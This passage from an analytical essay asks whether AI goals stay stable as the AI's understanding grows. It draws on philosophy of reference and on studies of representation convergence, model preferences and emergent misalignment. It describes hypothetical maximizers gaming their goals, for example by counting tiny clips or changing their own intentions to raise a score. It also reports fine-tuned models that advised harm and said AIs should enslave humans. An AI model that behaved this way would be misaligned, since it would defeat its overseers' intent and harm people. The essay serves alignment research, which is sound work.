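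Turner asked why the AI would care about glittering things instead of diamonds, when it could care about both. He agreed that getting the right concept to take hold is difficult, but thought this was a research problem that fairly simple methods might solve. He also repeated that an AI that mainly wants diamonds will, when it reflects, reject any plan to adopt a goal that would produce no diamonds. But this reply assumes that diamonds are already the AI's main concern when it begins to reflect, which is part of what Soares doubts.

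A commenter on Turner's post noted that the story requires early learning to have a lasting effect, so that "diamond" gets established before rival concepts do. The commenter suspected that this happens less in very large networks, which may instead strengthen every concept that fits the rewards. Penalties for approaching sapphires and chairs would weaken some rival concepts, but only those that the trainers thought to test.

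Soares and Turner disagree about which concepts would control the AI's behavior. Neither argues that the concept of a diamond would disappear or turn into something else as the AI learned more physics. The AI Soares describes could understand diamonds perfectly and still make something else. In that case, the natural abstraction hypothesis would be true but wouldn't help anyone who wanted diamonds. Soares's objection, like Ngo's argument from conflicting goals, has little bearing on an AI that has a single goal from the start.

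Turner lists a change of ontology among his open questions, but his example concerns the AI's picture of itself. The AI might at first think of itself as a robot, then discover that it is a program running on many servers. The diamonds would be unaffected, but the AI might no longer know what it means to be near one. A goal that refers to the agent's own location could therefore fail even if "diamond" is as natural as a concept can be.

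A powerful AI might also look for whatever triggers its diamond concept most strongly, which could be a strange object or image rather than a diamond. Turner thinks the AI might do this a little by accident, but he doesn't expect it to do so on purpose. He compares the AI to someone who wants to spend time with friends. That person could plan to fool himself into believing he was with them, but the plan wouldn't appeal to him because he can see that he would actually be alone. This is convincing if the AI judges plans by their predicted results, but an AI that chose whatever triggered its diamond concept most strongly would have no reason to reject something that wasn't a diamond.

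### Restating a goal while keeping the original

An agent may also restate its goal when nothing is wrong with its old concepts. The commenter who discussed the turning gear with Ngo gave the example of someone who cares about two friends and has to make plans for a whole country. Working out how each policy affects them would take too long, so the planner adopts the goal of improving the economy they live in. Even an agent whose model of the world had been perfect from the beginning, and who never went through an ontological crisis, would do this to save time. The agent would pursue the new goal, which covers millions of people, only as a means of helping its two friends.

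Ngo agreed about the agent with a perfect model but argued that people's broader goals often do become final ones. The commenter attributed this to drift, in which people who spend most of their time thinking about large groups gradually forget why they started. An ideal agent would always keep track of which goals were means. Ngo thought drift was part of the explanation but that broader concepts also change the narrower ones. Before Darwin, people could see that animals were well suited to their surroundings, but the idea was vague and mixed up with theology. The theory of evolution showed that their old concept had never been clear. Something similar happens to friendships when students acquire strong political beliefs and begin to see their friends as members of political groups. The commenter conceded that example but not the general point.

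The two explanations have different consequences for a paperclip maximizer. A maximizer that ran a continent's industry might adopt a yearly target for steel production. If it later found a cheaper metal, it would abandon the target, as long as it remembered what the steel was for. Remembering takes little effort if its model still contains a concept of paperclips, so this kind of drift would be an avoidable mistake. Ngo's explanation applies if the maximizer discovers that its concept of a paperclip was unclear. It would then have to decide whether bent staples count as paperclips, even if it had never had a steel target.

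Drift wouldn't necessarily make goals simpler, either. Ngo pointed out that the strategies an agent stores for later use can be much more complicated than the values they serve, and may apply in far fewer situations. A paperclip maximizer that forgot about paperclips and kept only its production targets might end up wanting a certain tonnage of steel from each of several hundred mills.

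## Does it matter whether a goal names a natural kind or an artifact?

A diamond maximizer whose concept of diamond survives a change of physics still has to know which things the concept covers. If a stone passes its old tests for diamond but counts as something else under its new physics, the maximizer can go by either the tests or the physics. Philosophers of language have argued since the 1970s about what words refer to in such cases. Many of them think that words for natural kinds, such as "gold", work differently from words for artifacts, such as "paperclip". Learning more might therefore affect an agent's goals about gold differently from its goals about paperclips.

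### Water on Twin Earth

In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagines Twin Earth, a planet almost exactly like ours. The liquid in its lakes looks and tastes like water, and its people call it "water", but it is a different compound, which Putnam calls XYZ. In 1750, nobody on either planet knew enough chemistry to tell the two liquids apart. A man named Oscar on Earth and his double on Twin Earth could have had exactly the same thoughts and feelings about what they drank. Putnam argues that "water" still referred to H₂O when Oscar said it and to XYZ when his double did. If he is right, what a word refers to depends partly on the speaker's surroundings.

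Putnam's explanation is that people teach a word like "water" by pointing to samples. The word then covers whatever is the same liquid as the samples, even if nobody yet knows what makes two liquids the same. For any thing x in any possible world,

x is water if and only if x is the same liquid as our samples in the actual world.

Being the same liquid means sharing the important physical properties, which for water normally means being made of H₂O. Saul Kripke had independently reached a similar view, and called words like "water" rigid designators because they refer to the same thing in every possible world. Even in a world where XYZ filled the lakes, XYZ would not be what we call water.

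On this account, a discovery can show that speakers misapplied a word without changing what they meant by it. Putnam supposes that Archimedes had a piece of metal that passed every test for gold known in his day but that modern chemists could easily tell from gold. Archimedes would have called it gold, and Putnam thinks he would have been wrong. If someone had shown him that the metal separated into two different metals when melted, and then explained the structure of gold, he would probably have agreed that it wasn't gold.

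Suppose an agent has the goal of collecting gold and knows only the tests that Archimedes knew. Some of the metal it collects passes those tests but isn't gold. If its goal works like Putnam's "gold", the agent will throw that metal out once it learns about atoms, and it will regard collecting it as a mistake. Its behavior changes, but its goal stays the same. If its goal was to collect whatever passed the old tests, it will keep the metal, because the discovery doesn't bear on that goal. An agent that defers to science may therefore have to revise its plans more often than one that doesn't, even though its goal is just as stable.

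Deferring to science still leaves some choices open because, according to Putnam, which properties count as important depends on people's interests. "Water" may mean the pure compound or the stuff in Lake Michigan. People usually mean a liquid by it, but they sometimes call a single molecule "water", and Putnam allows that someone might even call XYZ "water" if they were using it as water. He later distanced himself from Kripke's view that kinds have essences. *Externalism without Essentialism*, a paper on Putnam's theory, considers that view untenable given how scientists classify things. Ordinary speakers are also less decided about Twin Earth than Putnam was. In experiments, they tend to judge that the liquid there is water in one sense but not in another.

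A goal may also name a kind whose members share no hidden structure. Putnam points out that cases of some diseases, such as tuberculosis, turned out to have a common cause, while cases of others have only symptoms in common. If the samples of water had shared only their taste and appearance, anything with enough of those features would have been water. A goal about such a kind would still be defined by the tests it started with.

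### Jade, heavy water and the choice between candidates

Samples can also turn out to have more than one hidden structure. According to *"Jade" By Any Other Name*, from the American Museum of Natural History, Europeans took the word "jade" from the Spanish name for a stone that Mesoamericans wore to cure colic, and later applied it to carvings from China. In 1780, the geologist A. G. Werner named the traditional Chinese material nephrite. In 1863, the chemist Augustin Damour analyzed a carving made of a somewhat harder stone and found a different mineral, which he named jadeite. Nephrite contains calcium, magnesium and iron, while jadeite contains sodium and aluminum, but people went on calling both jade.

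A jade maximizer that read Damour's results would have to decide whether to count both nephrite and jadeite or only one of them. Putnam's account would let it count both as two kinds of jade. He says the same would have been true of water if both H₂O and XYZ had been common on Earth. But this answer depends on which samples people happened to collect before they knew any chemistry, so an agent trained only on nephrite could regard jadeite as a good imitation.

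Joseph LaPorte, in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, argues that such choices are common in science. In his view, biologists made "whales are not fish" true by refining a vague word in light of facts that earlier speakers could not have anticipated. They did not discover that whales had never been fish in the earlier sense of the word. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds that experts don't follow a consistent policy, since they persuaded the public to stop calling whales fish but simply decided that "jade" would cover two natural kinds.

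LaPorte extends the argument to chemistry with a planet called Deuterium Earth, whose ocean consists of heavy water, which is water whose hydrogen atoms each contain an extra neutron. He concludes that chemists did not discover that heavy water is a kind of water. Massimi (2012) disputes this in *Dwatery ocean*. The diamond maximizer faces almost the same decision about carbon-14. If LaPorte is right, it could know everything about isotopes and still not learn whether it had wanted carbon-14 diamonds all along, because its original goal didn't specify whether they count.

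LaPorte allows that samples help to fix what a word refers to. But a fossil of *Tyrannosaurus rex* is also a dinosaur, an animal and a big thing, so pointing at it doesn't by itself pick out the species (the "qua problem"). LaPorte answers that a biologist who uses a fossil to introduce a name also says what sort of thing she is naming, such as the species the fossil belongs to. A few words of description rule out dinosaurs and big things in general, though they may leave some cases open.

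Engineers who train an AI on samples of diamond have a harder version of this problem. The samples are also examples of carbon, crystals and gems. If the AI learned to seek carbon, graphite would satisfy its goal equally well. A comment on *Can few shot learning teach AI right from wrong*, a LessWrong post, points out that the true explanation of a set of training examples is that humans picked them. An AI could therefore learn to seek whatever humans would pick. Engineers can add examples that separate these possibilities, such as a lump of graphite labeled "no", but they can't assume that the AI will take the samples to mean "this kind of stone".

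Still, the choices LaPorte describes are narrow. The jade maximizer has to choose between two green stones, and the diamond maximizer has to decide whether a rare isotope counts. Neither choice gives the agent a reason to start collecting gold. The reviewer of LaPorte's book also doubts that people constantly try to make their concepts more precise, and sees no benefit in persuading anyone that snakes are lizards. An agent could likewise leave its concept vague until a decision depended on making it precise.

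### Pencils that turn out to be alive

Putnam thought that his account applied to artifacts too. Borrowing an example from Rogers Albritton, he imagined scientists discovering that pencils are organisms, with nerves and organs inside, and that they produce offspring. If this is conceivable, he argued, then being an artifact can't be part of the meaning of "pencil". The word must refer to whatever has the same nature as the normal pencils around us. He was less firm about this than about water. He allowed that people might react to the discovery by saying that there are no pencils, because they think they already know roughly what a pencil is.

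Stephen Schwartz objected that pencils have no underlying nature to discover. Their form and function make them pencils, and competent speakers already know both. Even if every pencil so far had been an organism, a carpenter who then put a graphite rod into a wooden stick would seem to have made a pencil, though it lacked the others' nerves and organs. Kelemen and Carey (2007) describe a similar contrast, common in writing on concepts. The discovery of genes helped explain what tigers are, but no science could reveal the true nature of baseball bats, though it might help someone design a better one.

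Hilary Kornblith defended an account closer to Putnam's, in which function can fix what an artifact word refers to, much as atomic structure fixes what "gold" refers to (Güngör 2023). An archaeologist could therefore name a set of bronze objects she had dug up and believe for years that they were candleholders before discovering that they were weights for fishing nets. She would learn this from evidence about the people who used them, and the chemistry of bronze would be of little help.

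Amie Thomasson (2003) gives more authority to makers. Everybody could once have been completely wrong about what gold is, but the first makers of paperclips could not have been completely wrong about what a paperclip is, because their intentions set the standard. They could still fail to meet it, for example if the wire snapped whenever they bent it. An archaeologist can be as wrong about somebody else's artifacts as a chemist can be about gold. *On the semantics of artifactual kind terms* (2021) describes the wider debate as open, and "pencil", "chair" and "television" may not all work the same way.

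On all these accounts, most discoveries in physics leave a paperclip goal unchanged. When the maximizer learns that steel and paper are both excitations of quantum fields, the steel still holds the paper, and the intentions of the people who bent the wire haven't changed. Only Putnam's version gives physics much of a role, and even there the shared nature of paperclips would probably be their purpose, since some are steel and some are plastic. But any new discovery about carbon could change a goal about diamond. In at least this respect, goals about fundamental things are less stable than goals about artifacts, contrary to the usual assumption.

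### A clip too small to hold paper

The accounts help less when the maximizer considers making its clips smaller. A clip made from 10,000 iron atoms would be a few dozen nanometers long, while a sheet of paper is about 100,000 nanometers thick. If such a clip counts, an agent that gets a point for each clip has good reason to make only clips of that size.

| What makes something a paperclip | Does the tiny clip count? |
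|---|---|
| The same hidden structure as ordinary clips | Unclear, since steel and plastic clips share no such structure |
| A description of its form and use | Only if the right form is enough |
| Its function | Not if it must be able to hold paper |
| Its makers' intentions | Not by the standard of human makers |

Each of these answers has a loophole. Most people would call a clip bent completely straight a ruined paperclip, even though it can't hold paper. Its function is what it was made to do, even if it can no longer do it. The maximizer could claim that its tiny clips are defective paperclips, because they copy a design that people kept using because it held paper. This reading is strained, but an agent looking for easy ways to raise its score might have no better way to decide than the exact wording of its goal.

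Defining paperclips by their makers' intentions becomes a problem when the makers change. Once the maximizer has replaced every human factory, it is the only maker left. On Thomasson's account, it could invent a new kind of tiny object and set the standard for it. It is less clear whether those objects could count as paperclips, because a paperclip maker has to intend roughly what earlier makers intended. The maximizer knows that they wanted something to hold paper together. But if its goal refers to whatever paperclip makers currently intend, it can raise its score by changing its own intentions.

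If a maximizer turned every forest into factories, it would also have to decide whether a clip is still a paperclip when there is no paper left. No discovery about steel would favor either answer. The maximizer might reason that its clips still count because they would hold paper if there were any. But if it thought that a paperclip has to belong to a living practice of fastening sheets together, it would have to preserve some paper, and perhaps some people to use it.

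Goals about natural kinds also depend on other people, but less permanently. Putnam admits that he can't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still refers to elms because some people in his linguistic community can. He calls this the division of linguistic labor. A machine with a goal about elms could rely on botanists in the same way. If no people were left, it could still examine the trees itself, but it could not find out whether a tiny clip is a paperclip by examining the clip.

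The smallest piece of gold is a single atom with 79 protons, so a maximizer that counts gold atoms gains nothing by dividing a bar into specks. Diamond is an arrangement of atoms, and a loose definition of it can include things that aren't diamond. Suppose an AI scores one point for every carbon atom bonded to four others. The central atom in a molecule of neopentane, a gas at room temperature, would qualify. However, the molecule's other four carbon atoms would not, while nearly all the atoms in a large diamond crystal would, so the AI would score more points from the same carbon by making crystals. The engineer's loose wording does little harm in this case because the highest-scoring arrangement is still something people would recognize as diamond.

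### Reference magnets

Nothing so far in the semantics of gold, diamond or paperclips pulls one goal toward another, but an idea from the philosopher David Lewis might. As David Chalmers recounts, Lewis was responding in "Putnam's Paradox" to another of Putnam's arguments, which threatened to show that words have no definite reference. An interpreter can match a theory's words to things in the world in many different ways that all make its sentences true. For example, they could take every name to refer to whatever is one meter to the left of its usual bearer, "red" to mean "one meter to the left of something red", and so on. If truth were the only test, this interpretation would be as good as the normal one. Adding a sentence to the theory, such as "words refer to what causes people to use them", doesn't help, because the interpreter can reinterpret that sentence too.

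Lewis replied that natural properties, the ones that mark real similarities between things, are better candidates for reference than others, whatever anyone believes about them. Philosophers call them reference magnets, which Dunaway and McPherson describe roughly as properties that are comparatively easy to refer to. When people's use of a word fits several candidates about equally well, the word refers to the most natural one.

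Pruss (2014), in *Reference magnetism and anti-reductionism*, describes the correct interpretation as the best compromise between naturalness and charity, where charity means making as much as possible of what people say come out true. He suggests measuring naturalness by how complicated it is to express a property in fundamental terms. The best interpretation I could then be the one that minimizes

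E(I) + k · L(I)

where E(I) is the number of statements that I makes false, L(I) is the length of the definitions it needs, and k is the weight given to naturalness. This has the same form as the trade-off between simple values and old values in Ngo's account of systematization. Pruss doesn't write the formula himself, but it makes the consequences easier to see.

In the case of Archimedes and his odd metal, everything he said about his collection would be true if his word meant "element 79 or that other stuff", whereas he made one mistake if it meant "element 79". The second definition is shorter, and a moderate k makes it worth the mistake. The same reasoning would settle the case of carbon-14. "Six protons" is a shorter condition than "six protons and fewer than eight neutrons", so if nothing in the diamond maximizer's training bears on isotopes, its goal covers carbon-14 too. A follower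 of Lewis can therefore hold that there is already a fact about what the term covers in such cases, even though LaPorte thinks we have to decide it.

The formula makes a paperclip goal more natural if the goal doesn't mention paper. A condition on the shape of a piece of metal is already long in the language of physics, and mentioning paper makes it much longer because the interpreter has to define paper too. Without that mention, the tiny clips count. This is the best argument from the theory of meaning for a pull toward natural targets, and it would take the paperclip maximizer some way toward squiggles without any pressure on its memory or its training.

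How far the pull goes depends on k. People buy paperclips to hold pages together and complain about ones that don't, so an interpretation of "paperclip" that ignored paper would make many of their statements false. If k were large enough to outweigh those statements, it would also outweigh most of what people say about everything else, and "paperclip" might as well mean "electron". A smaller k would only break ties, including the carbon-14 and excluding the clips. The two maximizers would be no closer to wanting the same thing, because gold, diamond and the other natural candidates are all different magnets.

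It's also uncertain which properties are natural. LaPorte connects naturalness with usefulness in explanations. His reviewer replies that "reinforced concrete beam" helps to explain why many buildings stand up but would be odd to call natural, whereas "gonadotropin-releasing hormone antagonist" explains very little but sounds much more natural. Both would probably be extremely unnatural by Pruss's measure. If how natural a property is depends on the interpreter's interests, different interpreters will find different reference magnets. Chalmers finds reference magnetism interesting but sees little reason to believe its radical versions, on which the world fixes what people refer to largely independently of how their minds work.

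### Correct interpretation and actual behavior

Even if Lewis was right about what a goal refers to, the agent may not act accordingly. Suppose a robot sorts metal with a program that checks color, weight and softness, and the correct interpretation of its goal is "collect gold". The robot then makes a mistake when it stores a lump of Archimedes' odd metal. But it will keep storing such lumps even after another part of its software has learned to count protons, because the program scores only color, weight and softness, and the lumps get the highest score.

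Archimedes would have changed his mind because he already cared about what gold really was. Putnam's account depends on this deference to the facts, as he acknowledges when he argues from what speakers intend their words to cover. A robot would need some equivalent, such as a rule to seek whatever shares a structure with its samples and to update its tests as its knowledge of chemistry improves. A discovery about atoms would then change its behavior because the engineers had designed it to, though they could equally well have kept the tests fixed.

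Language models might seem to acquire the habit automatically, since they learn from people who have it. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argued in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) that theories like Kripke's can apply to AI systems if philosophers first remove the parts that fit only human speakers. More recent papers discuss whether the models' words refer to anything. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes Mandelkern and Linzen's argument that people can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having seen it because they belong to a community that has long used the name, and that a model trained on that community's writing may inherit the reference in much the same way. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) credits Koch with a similar argument for proper names and some general terms, but raises the concern that such arguments make reference too thin by treating it as only a historical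 link between a word in the output and an object.

If the inheritance argument works, then "gold" in a model's output refers to element 79, and "paperclip" refers to something for holding paper. We would still know little about what the model would do with a factory. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) argues that a theory of linguistic meaning can count a model's words as meaningful without crediting it with mental states such as beliefs. Such a theory makes it easier to show that the words mean something, but it also allows a model to write meaningful sentences about paperclips without having any goal that involves them.

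A machine that did have such a goal might soon stop using the word as English speakers do. Suppose it runs all the factories, labels its tiny products "paperclips" in the records, and trains its successors on those records. After enough generations, nearly every use of the word would be about objects that had never touched paper. The successors would still inherit a reference by the mechanism that Mandelkern and Linzen describe, but it would come from the factories' use of the word rather than from English speakers'.

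## What do trained AI models show about shared concepts and shared values?

Researchers can study existing neural networks to see which concepts machines form and which outcomes they prefer. We can't learn either from theories of reference. There is reasonably good evidence that different networks form similar broad concepts. The evidence that networks come to share goals is much weaker, and training on human text explains most of it.

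### Comparing pictures with captions

A network turns each photograph or sentence it processes into a long list of numbers called a representation. The numbers in one network don't correspond to those in another, so researchers compare which inputs each network represents similarly. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a single statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects, much as networks receive only pictures and text of the world.

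Their main test used pictures from Wikipedia and the captions that go with them. For each picture, a vision model finds the k pictures it treats as most similar. A language model does the same with the captions. The score is the average share of these neighbors that the two models have in common:

score = (1/n) Σᵢ |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k

Here n is the number of pairs, and A(i) and B(i) are the two models' sets of neighbors for pair i. Better language models had neighbor sets more like those of vision models. In a separate test of 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks were more alike. But the score for pictures and captions reached only 0.16. With k set at 10, this means the models shared fewer than two neighbors out of ten on average, although unrelated models would share only about one in a hundred. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

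Huh and colleagues suggested several causes for this convergence in representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, and larger networks are more likely to find the best of them. Training also favors simple solutions, perhaps more strongly in larger networks. Ngo's argument about squiggles starts from a similar pressure toward simplicity, but Huh and colleagues apply it only to how a network represents data, not to its goals.

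They also described an idealized world in which convergence would be exact. Some networks learn by predicting which observations occur close together. With enough data, such a network arrives at a representation f in which

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a | b) / P(a)] + c

The left side measures how similar the network's representations of a and b are. The right side measures how much more often a occurs near b than it does in general, plus a constant. If pictures and sentences matched one to one, these probabilities would be the same for pictures as for sentences, so a vision network and a language network would learn the same similarities. Real pictures and sentences don't match this way. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that a belief in free speech is hard to draw, and that a description of a total eclipse leaves out much of what it is like to see one.

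### Problems with the measurements

Several teams reexamined the hypothesis in 2026. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some similarity scores rise with the size of the networks even when the networks have nothing in common. One such score is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the whole pattern of similarities among inputs instead of just each input's nearest neighbors. Networks that use more numbers to represent each input get higher CKA scores by chance. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, which gives deeper networks more chances of a lucky match.

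To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and computed the score again many times. They then took a high value from these shuffled scores, τ, as the new zero:

calibrated score = (raw score − τ) / (1 − τ)

A raw score below τ counts as zero. If the raw score is 0.5 and τ is 0.4, the calibrated score is 0.17. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration, while the correlation for shared neighbors stayed near 0.85. More capable language models matched the vision models more closely on which items were neighbors, but not on how far apart the items were.

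Even the agreement about neighbors may be coarse. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, noted that the original test used only 1,024 pairs. In such a small collection, two models may both choose a picture of a car because nothing else is closer. In a larger one, the vision model might find a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When they increased the collection to 15 million pairs, the overlap among ten neighbors fell from 0.135 to 0.008. When they instead compared the nearest 1% of the collection, whatever its size, the overlap stayed stable. They concluded that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the items within each category differently.

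They also tested 55 language models and found that recent ones didn't continue the original trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge, where agreement with the vision models leveled off as scores rose. The trend did partly continue on two older tests that are closer to predicting text.

Researchers still disagree about how much of their overall structure networks share. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) connected all the items in each network's representation with the shortest possible set of links, then compared which links appeared in two networks' representations. More capable models shared more links, but the trend flattened when the lengths of the links also had to match. The paper took this as evidence of convergence beyond local neighborhoods. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) replied that about 88%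 of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbor, so this test largely repeats the earlier test of local neighborhoods.

Shi and colleagues also criticized the other studies. They found that calibrating the best match over all layers could reverse a trend. In one family of language models, it turned a rise in CKA with size (0.68) into a fall (−0.85). The trend did not reverse when they compared fixed layers. They also attributed at least part of the collapse in Koepke's test to the finer comparisons that a larger collection requires. This can't easily explain the whole collapse, because pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still shared between 35% and 62% of their neighbors in the larger collections. But their explanation leaves open whether networks are converging in overall structure.

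Shared broad categories suggest that a paperclip maximizer with a better model of the world will still group paperclips together, which would help it keep its original goal. But the agent also has to decide whether bent staples and tiny clips count, and the cross-modal evidence is weakest for such fine distinctions. The distances between concepts also matter if the agent gives partial credit to things that resemble paperclips. Two agents might agree that a staple is the object most similar to a paperclip, but one might give it half a point and the other a tenth of a point.

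The comparison between pictures and text may exaggerate this problem. An agent that learns better physics usually keeps the same sensors, and networks that receive the same kind of input agree much more closely. But even perfect agreement wouldn't determine what a concept refers to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) bases this objection on the "disjunction problem" in philosophy. For example, two networks might both place Archimedes' odd metal beside gold, but this wouldn't show whether their shared concept was "gold" or "gold or anything that passes the old tests".

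### Networks that predict the effects of actions

In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied networks that predict how a scene will change after an action. These are closer to the agents in this debate than networks that match pictures, which don't have to plan. The five simulated tasks included finding a way through a maze, pushing a block and moving a rope. Each system used a different vision network, which was kept fixed, and a predictor of the same design that learned from its output.

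Over ten rounds of training, several predictors came to group scenes more as a reference predictor did. They hadn't simply copied this grouping from their vision networks, since in most cases agreement after the first round was lower than it had been between the vision networks, and then rose. Li and colleagues also joined layers from two different predictors with a small adapter, and several of the combined systems still planned well. One predictor, whose vision network was a ResNet (an older design than the others), never became much like the reference. Agreement also didn't rise steadily when training continued for up to 50 rounds.

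These systems show that shared concepts don't determine an agent's goals. The experimenters supply the goal separately, as a picture of the scene they want, and a planner uses the predictor to find actions that produce that scene. The same predictor can help push a block left or right, and improving the predictor doesn't change which direction is the goal.

Networks that share concepts may still use information differently. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave language models 800 reasoning problems and divided each model's layers at the point where a simple test could first detect whether the model would answer correctly. The models' average similarity (CKA) was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. The models might have understood the questions similarly and then reasoned differently. However, in another of the paper's comparisons, untrained networks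 with random weights were more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612). Since Usama and Chang used uncalibrated CKA, the gap between early and late layers is only suggestive.

### Choosing between outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure models' preferences directly. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 language models pairs of these outcomes and asked which one the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would count as indifferent.

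They fitted a utility function to each model's answers. Each outcome x has an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If x is one unit better on average and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

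Larger models gave answers that fit such a function better. They were also less likely to prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random answers would produce a cycle like this in a quarter of all groups of three outcomes, but the largest models did so in less than 1%. Mazeika and colleagues also found that more capable models had more similar fitted utilities, which is the most direct evidence that capability correlates with shared goals.

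Later work confirms that the answers are coherent but raises doubts about whether they predict how models act. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and four subjects: religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of choices that hadn't been used to fit them. The study then used these rankings in behavioral experiments and reports a gap between the models' utilities and their behavior. A paperclip maximizer with that gap would consistently say it preferred more paperclips but do little to make them.

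Requiring a choice may also create preferences that a model wouldn't otherwise express. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 language models answer that they had no preference or that it depended on the situation. When asked about their preferences directly, the models gave these neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. Measurements of models' cultural values also changed with the format and wording of the questions in work by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, cited in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026).

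The coherence is real despite these criticisms. If the models were guessing when forced to choose, their answers would contain many more cycles. But a model can rank outcomes consistently without caring about them. For instance, it could learn from its training text how favorably people usually write about parrots and property rights, and answer accordingly.

The same explanation would account for models having similar preferences. A language model learns to assign probabilities to text, and developers train their models on much of the same text. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) notes that models which fitted the same source of text perfectly would all become the same model. They would then also give the same answers to questions about their preferences. Larger models fit their data better, so they should agree more even if intelligence does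 not lead to any particular values. Developers also train their assistants to behave in similar ways, which would further increase agreement.

Models can develop similar internal representations without reading the same documents. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared five independently developed models, each trained on one language (English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish or Italian). CKA, a measure of how similar representations are, ranged from 0.61 to 0.84 between the models for matched sentences and averaged about 0.18 for mismatched ones. In another family of models, similarity rose as the amount of training text grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes. The texts in these languages describe the same physical world, which would explain shared concepts. But they are also about human lives and concerns, so similar values in such models would not show that the values came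 from understanding the world.

Mazeika and colleagues also trained a model to match the preferences of a simulated assembly of citizens. This reduced its political bias, and the change carried over to new situations. If capability had drawn the model strongly toward its original preferences, changing them should have been difficult. The experiment suggests that further training can change a model's values while leaving most of its knowledge of the world in place.

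### From insecure code to general misbehavior

Further training can also change more than its designers intend. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained the language model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers coding requests with insecure code without warning the user. Afterward, the model sometimes gave dangerous advice and said that AIs should enslave humans, although the examples contained nothing of the kind. On a selected set of questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. Training on the same code didn't have this effect when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. So the model seems to have learned something about the assistant's intentions as well as about code.

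Training on other narrow subjects produces the same result. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models, trained on harmful examples about medicine, finance and sports respectively. On 168 questions about other subjects, with eight answers to each, the models gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time. The misalignment spread substantially to other subjects, but most answers were still acceptable.

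In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) investigated why models trained on bad medical advice don't usually learn to give such advice while otherwise behaving as before. They first showed that a model can learn this narrow behavior. While training a model on bad medical advice, they penalized it for answering differently from the original model on other subjects, measuring the difference by Kullback-Leibler divergence, as de Blanc did. The resulting model gave bad medical advice and behaved normally elsewhere.

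They then compared the narrow solution with the general one in two ways:

- Efficiency: they measured how well each solution fitted the bad medical advice for a given amount of change to the model, where the amount is the length (norm) of the list of numbers that training added. The general solution fitted the advice better with the same amount of change.
- Stability: they added random noise to what each model had learned, and measured how much worse it then fitted the bad medical advice. The narrow solution got worse faster.

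The general solution also had a larger effect on the model's predictions of ordinary text. This suggests that the model already relied on a broad distinction between good and bad behavior before its medical training. Using that distinction required a smaller change than learning a special rule for one subject. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to reach a different solution by changing the training schedule. They found no convincing case in which a model fitted the narrow examples just as well but behaved better in general. They could also use the model's internal activity before the narrow training to predict some of the differences between questions.

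Among experiments on trained models, these best support the idea that goals move toward simpler categories. When "bad advice" and "bad medical advice" fit the examples equally well, the model tends to learn the broader one. Ngo's argument depends on a similar tendency, and the added penalty acts much like the conservatism he describes.

However, the category these models generalize to, "bad behavior", is simple for a network trained on a great deal of human writing, even though defining it in terms of atoms would take an enormously long description. A similar AI trained to make paperclips might develop goals about office supplies, or about whatever its users asked for, but these experiments give no reason to expect goals about molecular squiggles. Models trained on medicine, finance and sports could all move toward the same category because they started with the same concepts. A network with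 different concepts might generalize in another direction.

Training also favors the broader category because the examples don't rule it out. Turner and colleagues could keep the misbehavior narrow by adding information about other subjects. An agent that already had a definite goal would have such information, because it could use that goal to judge that a world full of staplers contained no paperclips. And in all these experiments a training algorithm changed the model, rather than the model discovering something about the world and deciding that it should have broader goals.

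### An experiment on an agent that changes its own ontology

None of these experiments puts an agent through an ontological crisis. A language model trained on modern text learns about paperclips, atoms and quantum fields at the same time, along with what people have written about how they relate, so it never has to replace one picture of the world with another. To test whether better understanding itself changes goals, researchers would need agents that learned without human text, had definite goals from the start and had to restate those goals on their own.

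Researchers could do this in a simulated world of colored blocks. At first, each agent would see the world through a blurred camera and learn to predict how the blocks move. The researchers would then give it an arbitrary goal by assigning scores to the states in its model. One agent's goal might be to have as many red blocks as possible, and another's to have as few as possible. They could give a few hundred agents goals of varying complexity and pair each agent with one that had the exact opposite goal.

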